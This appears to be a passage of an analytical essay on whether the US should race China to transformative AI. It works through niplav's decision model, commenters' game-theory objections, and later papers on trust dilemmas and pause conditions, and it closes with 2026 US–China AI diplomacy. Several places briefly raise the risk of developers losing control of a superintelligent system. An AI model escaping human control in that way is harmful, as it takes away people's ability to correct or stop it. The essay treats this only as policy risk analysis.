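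- The user titotal objected that the outlook of China's leaders has changed massively several times in a century. OscarD thought superintelligence could put an end to such changes.
- Kevin Xia asked whether the US would remain a liberal democracy once it had AGI. OscarD agreed that the risk was real, but preferred a risk of autocracy to a country that is one already.
- Joseph_Chu argued that a nominally communist party is more likely to share the benefits of AI widely. OscarD worried that the state might neglect people who were neither economically useful nor politically powerful, but thought, without being sure, that the CCP would still share the benefits with them.

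OscarD was "fairly confident" that an American-led future would be better, but "quite uncertain" by how much. That confidence is enough reason to prefer an American win, but whether to race depends on how much better that future would be, because the difference has to be large enough to justify the danger.

Anthropic would presumably value a China-led future much less than niplav does. The company points to Xinjiang, where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications, and to Chinese exports of such systems, which have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. Its account is also evidence that a close race would be dangerous, since it expects companies in one to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments to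 hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

How bad a China-led future must be to justify a race depends on the danger. Suppose a China-led future has the same value whether or not there was a race. With the danger figures in the post, racing is better if it is worth less than 0.96, which is slightly more than an American-led future is worth. With niplav's own figures, racing is better only if it is worth less than about 0.56, or 0.66 with linked dates. Someone who agrees with OscarD that Chinese rule would lose most of the future's value could put it that low, and would then prefer to race even at a 60% risk of extinction.

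## The choices and reactions the model leaves out

Many of the comments on niplav's post concern the structure of the model more than its numbers. In the model, the US has only three options and China makes no decisions. niplav published no numbers for the alternatives that commenters proposed, but the inputs in the post are enough to calculate most of them.

### A slower US might still come first

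Under ceding, China builds TAI first in every draw. The commenter who had built a similar model objected that each side in a race speeds up because the other does, so if the US slowed down, there would be a good chance that China would too. niplav agreed, and named two options that the model lacks. The US could go more slowly and keep a better than 50% chance of coming first, or it could brake and raise the alarm so that China also slowed. niplav didn't know how to model either option, and wondered whether it would take differential equations. The commenter suggested the simpler approach of giving the US one chance of winning if it races and another if it doesn't.

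Suppose an American victory is worth 0.855 whether or not the US hurries, and a Chinese victory over a slow US is worth 0.722, the same as under ceding. Not racing is then worth more than racing if the slow US still has at least a 24% chance of coming first. With niplav's figure of 50%, not racing would be worth 0.79, compared with 0.755 for racing. A slower US would presumably also be safer. If going slower lowered its p(doom) by five percentage points, as it does for China, an 18% chance of coming first would be enough.

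The required chance of coming first is much higher with the linked dates, where China is one year behind, give or take a year. Racing is then worth 0.82, and a slow US has to come first 74% of the time (55% if it is also five points safer). Whether it could do so depends mainly on how China reacts. If China kept up its racing pace, the US could delay by only about four months and still reach 74%. If China took four years longer, as it does in the model when the US stays out, the US could delay by more than four years.

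### Pausing with racing as the fallback

Few people who want a pause want what niplav calls not racing. One commenter on LessWrong doubted that many of them would hand the race to China. The commenter thought they were more likely to want time for governments to work out regulations or to see whether something like MAGIC is possible, and that some would lift the pause if China refused to cooperate. An advocate of an international project said that a unilateral pause is politically unviable and unnecessary. The advocate added that it could make a treaty less likely, because China has less reason to negotiate if it knows that the US won't race in response.

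niplav replied that the analysis was not aimed at this advocate, because some people do favour stopping unilaterally, and with slightly different numbers they might be right. niplav also admitted to not having looked very thoroughly into what pause advocates want. One commenter did come close to the unilateral position. In this commenter's ideal policy, the US openly builds no AGI itself and threatens China with conventional escalation if China carries on. The commenter thought this had little political support at the time but could become plausible as the danger grew more obvious. niplav's model can't evaluate the threat, because none of its outcomes is a war.

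The model can be used to evaluate the advocate's position. If the US campaigns for MAGIC and races when the campaign fails, failure is worth 0.755 instead of 0.722. The 12.5% threshold then disappears, and any chance of success makes the campaign worthwhile, provided that campaigning has no downside.

If the US paused during the negotiations and China kept going, the US would lose ground. With the linked dates, a six-month American pause is worthwhile if it has at least a 17% chance of producing MAGIC. If the chance is 10%, the US should pause for no more than about three and a half months.

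A country might also agree and then cheat. niplav sketched a larger model with four outcomes: both countries join MAGIC and keep to it, China secretly defects, the US secretly defects, or they fail to agree and race. The advocate answered that defection becomes unlikely if everyone can track the supply of AI chips and only the shared project is supposed to use them for advanced AI. niplav was less confident, because someone may discover algorithms that need less computing power or a different kind, and developers may learn to spread parts of a training run over many sites, which would make the chips that countries already own more useful for cheating.

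On niplav's values, though, the agreement would not have to rule out secret projects completely. If a successful secret project in China is as bad as losing a race (0.64), joining MAGIC is still better than racing unless the chance of such a project is above 66%, or 47% with the linked dates. niplav had a different reason for not building the larger model, that small changes in the payoffs can drastically change game theory's predictions.

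### Spending a lead on safety

Another commenter pointed out that winning by a wide margin is different from making sure of a win. If China is well behind and TAI is near, the commenter argued, the US should use its lead to reduce the risks rather than race as fast as it can. Aschenbrenner had made the same point about a two-year lead. niplav agreed with the commenter, and thought that with shorter timelines and a wider gap "the answer could flip".

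Changing those two inputs would not be enough, because in the model as written, a wider gap can only favour racing. The answer can reverse only if the US can also choose to give up some of its lead to lower p(doom).

Suppose the US is two years ahead, again give or take a year, and spends one of them on safety. Its chance of winning falls from 98% to 84%. This is worthwhile if the extra year reduces the American p(doom) from 10% to about 6%. With a one-year lead, spending half of it is worthwhile only if p(doom) falls to about 5%. These are large reductions for the time spent, and they are less likely if, as niplav believes, human effort doesn't affect the risk much. If p(doom) starts at 60%, niplav's own estimate, it matters much less who wins, so spending a year of a two-year lead is worthwhile if it lowers p(doom) by about one percentage point.

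### The prisoner's dilemma

The objection that drew the longest discussion was that niplav had treated a game between two players as a decision by one. A commenter argued that the US and China are in a prisoner's dilemma if both think the world would be better off taking AI slowly. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

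The commenter called niplav's method "naive CDT-ish" reasoning. In causal decision theory (CDT), an agent compares the effects of its possible actions and treats the other player's choice as unaffected by its own. The commenter said this reliably gives the wrong answer in a "mirrored" dilemma, where the players think so much alike that they always make the same choice. The only possible results are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better.

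Others replied that the US and China are nothing like copies of each other, and that causal reasoning doesn't always recommend defection anyway. Countries act repeatedly and respond to what the other has done, so a country that defects now may be worse off later. But if both know how many rounds there will be, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. Cooperation can survive if another round is always likely enough, though one participant noted that this is a strong condition because it has to hold after any number of rounds. Another doubted that real governments reason backwards from the last round. A country that expects its rival to copy its last move can do better by cooperating, even in a game of known length. The commenter who had raised the objection conceded that there is little theory about players who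 resemble each other only imperfectly.

The race to TAI is partly like a repeated game, because each country can see many of the other's moves, such as new data centres and export controls, and respond to them. But the arrival of TAI may well be the last round, and both countries may be able to see it coming. Retaliation is a weak threat against a country that expects to be safe from it soon.

On the missing game theory, niplav wrote, "I don't know how to quantitatively model game-theoretic considerations here", and regretted leaving it out.

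### A trust dilemma instead

Later that year, in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) disputed that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They start from the assumptions of people who want to race, namely that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They argue that, if so, racing threatens a government's survival in three ways. A rival may attack before the project is finished. The developers may lose control of a system that is, by assumption, stronger than any army. And whoever controls it at home could overthrow the government, so winning the race might end American democracy.

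If these dangers are large enough, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does, which is called a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table, read in the usual order, gives the 2 to the country that holds back, but this contradicts their text.) A country with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will is more than one in nine.

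For the US, niplav's numbers form a trust dilemma. Joining MAGIC is worth 0.98, more than any American victory, but if China races, racing (0.755) is better than not racing (0.722). So niplav's result covers only the half of the dilemma in which China has already chosen to race.

In a trust dilemma the players need a way to reassure each other, and Katzke and Futerman suggest inspections. Arms control often fails because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. They think ASI would be easier to police than most technologies, since it would need the very largest data centres and no economy can depend on it before it exists. They acknowledge that distributed training or more efficient algorithms would make inspection harder. Niplav had the same worry about tracking chips.

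### When self-interested states would pause

A trust dilemma requires that neither country would want to race if the other held back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model to find out when that is true. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model two countries each choose to race or to pause, and four quantities determine the outcome:

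- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, *W*, from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (winner takes all)
- the cost of losing control, *C*, measured against a safe victory worth 1
- the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build ASI, *σ*

A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C* to both countries. A winner that paused is certain to be safe, and one that raced is safe with probability *s* = 0.85. Roussel and colleagues base this 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers, though they note that median forecasts of extinction are often closer to 5%. Racing also makes a country faster by *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*.

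If *P* is a country's chance of winning when both make the same choice, it will pause alongside a pausing rival when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e<sup>−*B*</sup>)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1,

and it will pause even against a racing rival when

*C* ≥ *sW*(e<sup>*B*</sup> − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

These conditions produce the paper's four strategic worlds. In Preemption both countries race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust both could race or both could pause, depending on what each expects the other to do. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. The table applies the formulas to a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1), first for equal rivals and then for a leader with an 84% chance of winning, which is the US's chance based on the linked dates.

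| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Equal rivals | Leader with an 84% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.6 to 2.1 | Depends on trust | Both race |
| 2.1 to 3.4 | Depends on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 3.4 to 8.9 | Depends on trust | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

The right-hand column includes an option that niplav's model lacks: going slowly and still finishing first. A leader that fears catastrophe enough will slow down even if its rival doesn't, because it will probably win anyway. A wider gap makes slowing down more attractive, which is the opposite of its effect in niplav's model.

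niplav's values are impartial. They measure how good a future is for everyone, so a Chinese victory in a race is only 0.15 worse than an American one, while extinction is 0.95 worse. A country whose stakes had those proportions would have a *C* of about 5.3 on the scale in the table. Two such countries would both pause if one had a clear lead, and would need only to trust each other if they were level. Real governments probably care much more about who wins. Katzke and Futerman assume that a government regards subjugation by a rival as no better than extinction, which corresponds to a *C* of 0, and at that level both countries race.

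Katzke and Futerman nevertheless expect cooperation, partly because holding back in their game means that nobody builds ASI, so nobody is subjugated. In the game of Roussel and colleagues, a pause makes ASI safe but somebody still wins it, so a country that pauses can end up at its rival's mercy. A consortium such as MAGIC would avoid that problem if it shared control, so self-interested governments might find it easier to accept than such a pause.

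Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments and the public increasingly fear losing control. Much of their evidence on governments is from 2023 and 2024, such as the first AI safety summit and the creation of national safety institutes. They also list simplifications in their model. Countries choose only once, which leaves out the whole argument about repeated play. Countries also can't choose to continue development with more attention to safety, which Roussel and colleagues suspect would be rational in some narrow circumstances.

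### Is China racing?

All of these models assume that China wants to win, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They advise the US to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. If they are right, the certainty of a Chinese victory is the weakest assumption in niplav's model, and an American sprint to beat China could cause China to start racing.

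Critics of a moratorium point to some evidence on the other side. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That shows what one company wants, but the government may want something else. Besides, a country that isn't racing now could start once it saw its rival pull ahead.

Rendall and colleagues also worry less than Katzke and Futerman about a preventive attack. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

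### The prospects of an agreement

By late 2026 the American and Chinese governments were at least discussing AI. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US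 and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week before the Shenzhen summit ended, the American position was still to cooperate on some risks while continuing to compete.

In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, and Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation. But Trump also opposed any global regulation that could stifle AI, and China's account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The most definite result was an agreement, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which he said had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That same week, the US tightened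 its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, says consensus is extremely hard to reach because of American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable.

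None of these measures would stop either country from building TAI, whereas MAGIC would take away both countries' right to build it. With an American president who opposes global rules, a 12.5% chance of such a consortium in the next few years looks too high. The fallback argument holds even at lower odds, as long as the US gives up nothing while it negotiates. The incident channel might also build some of the trust a larger agreement would require. But it is for reporting accidents, and enforcing a consortium's monopoly would require inspecting data centres before anyone starts a forbidden training run.
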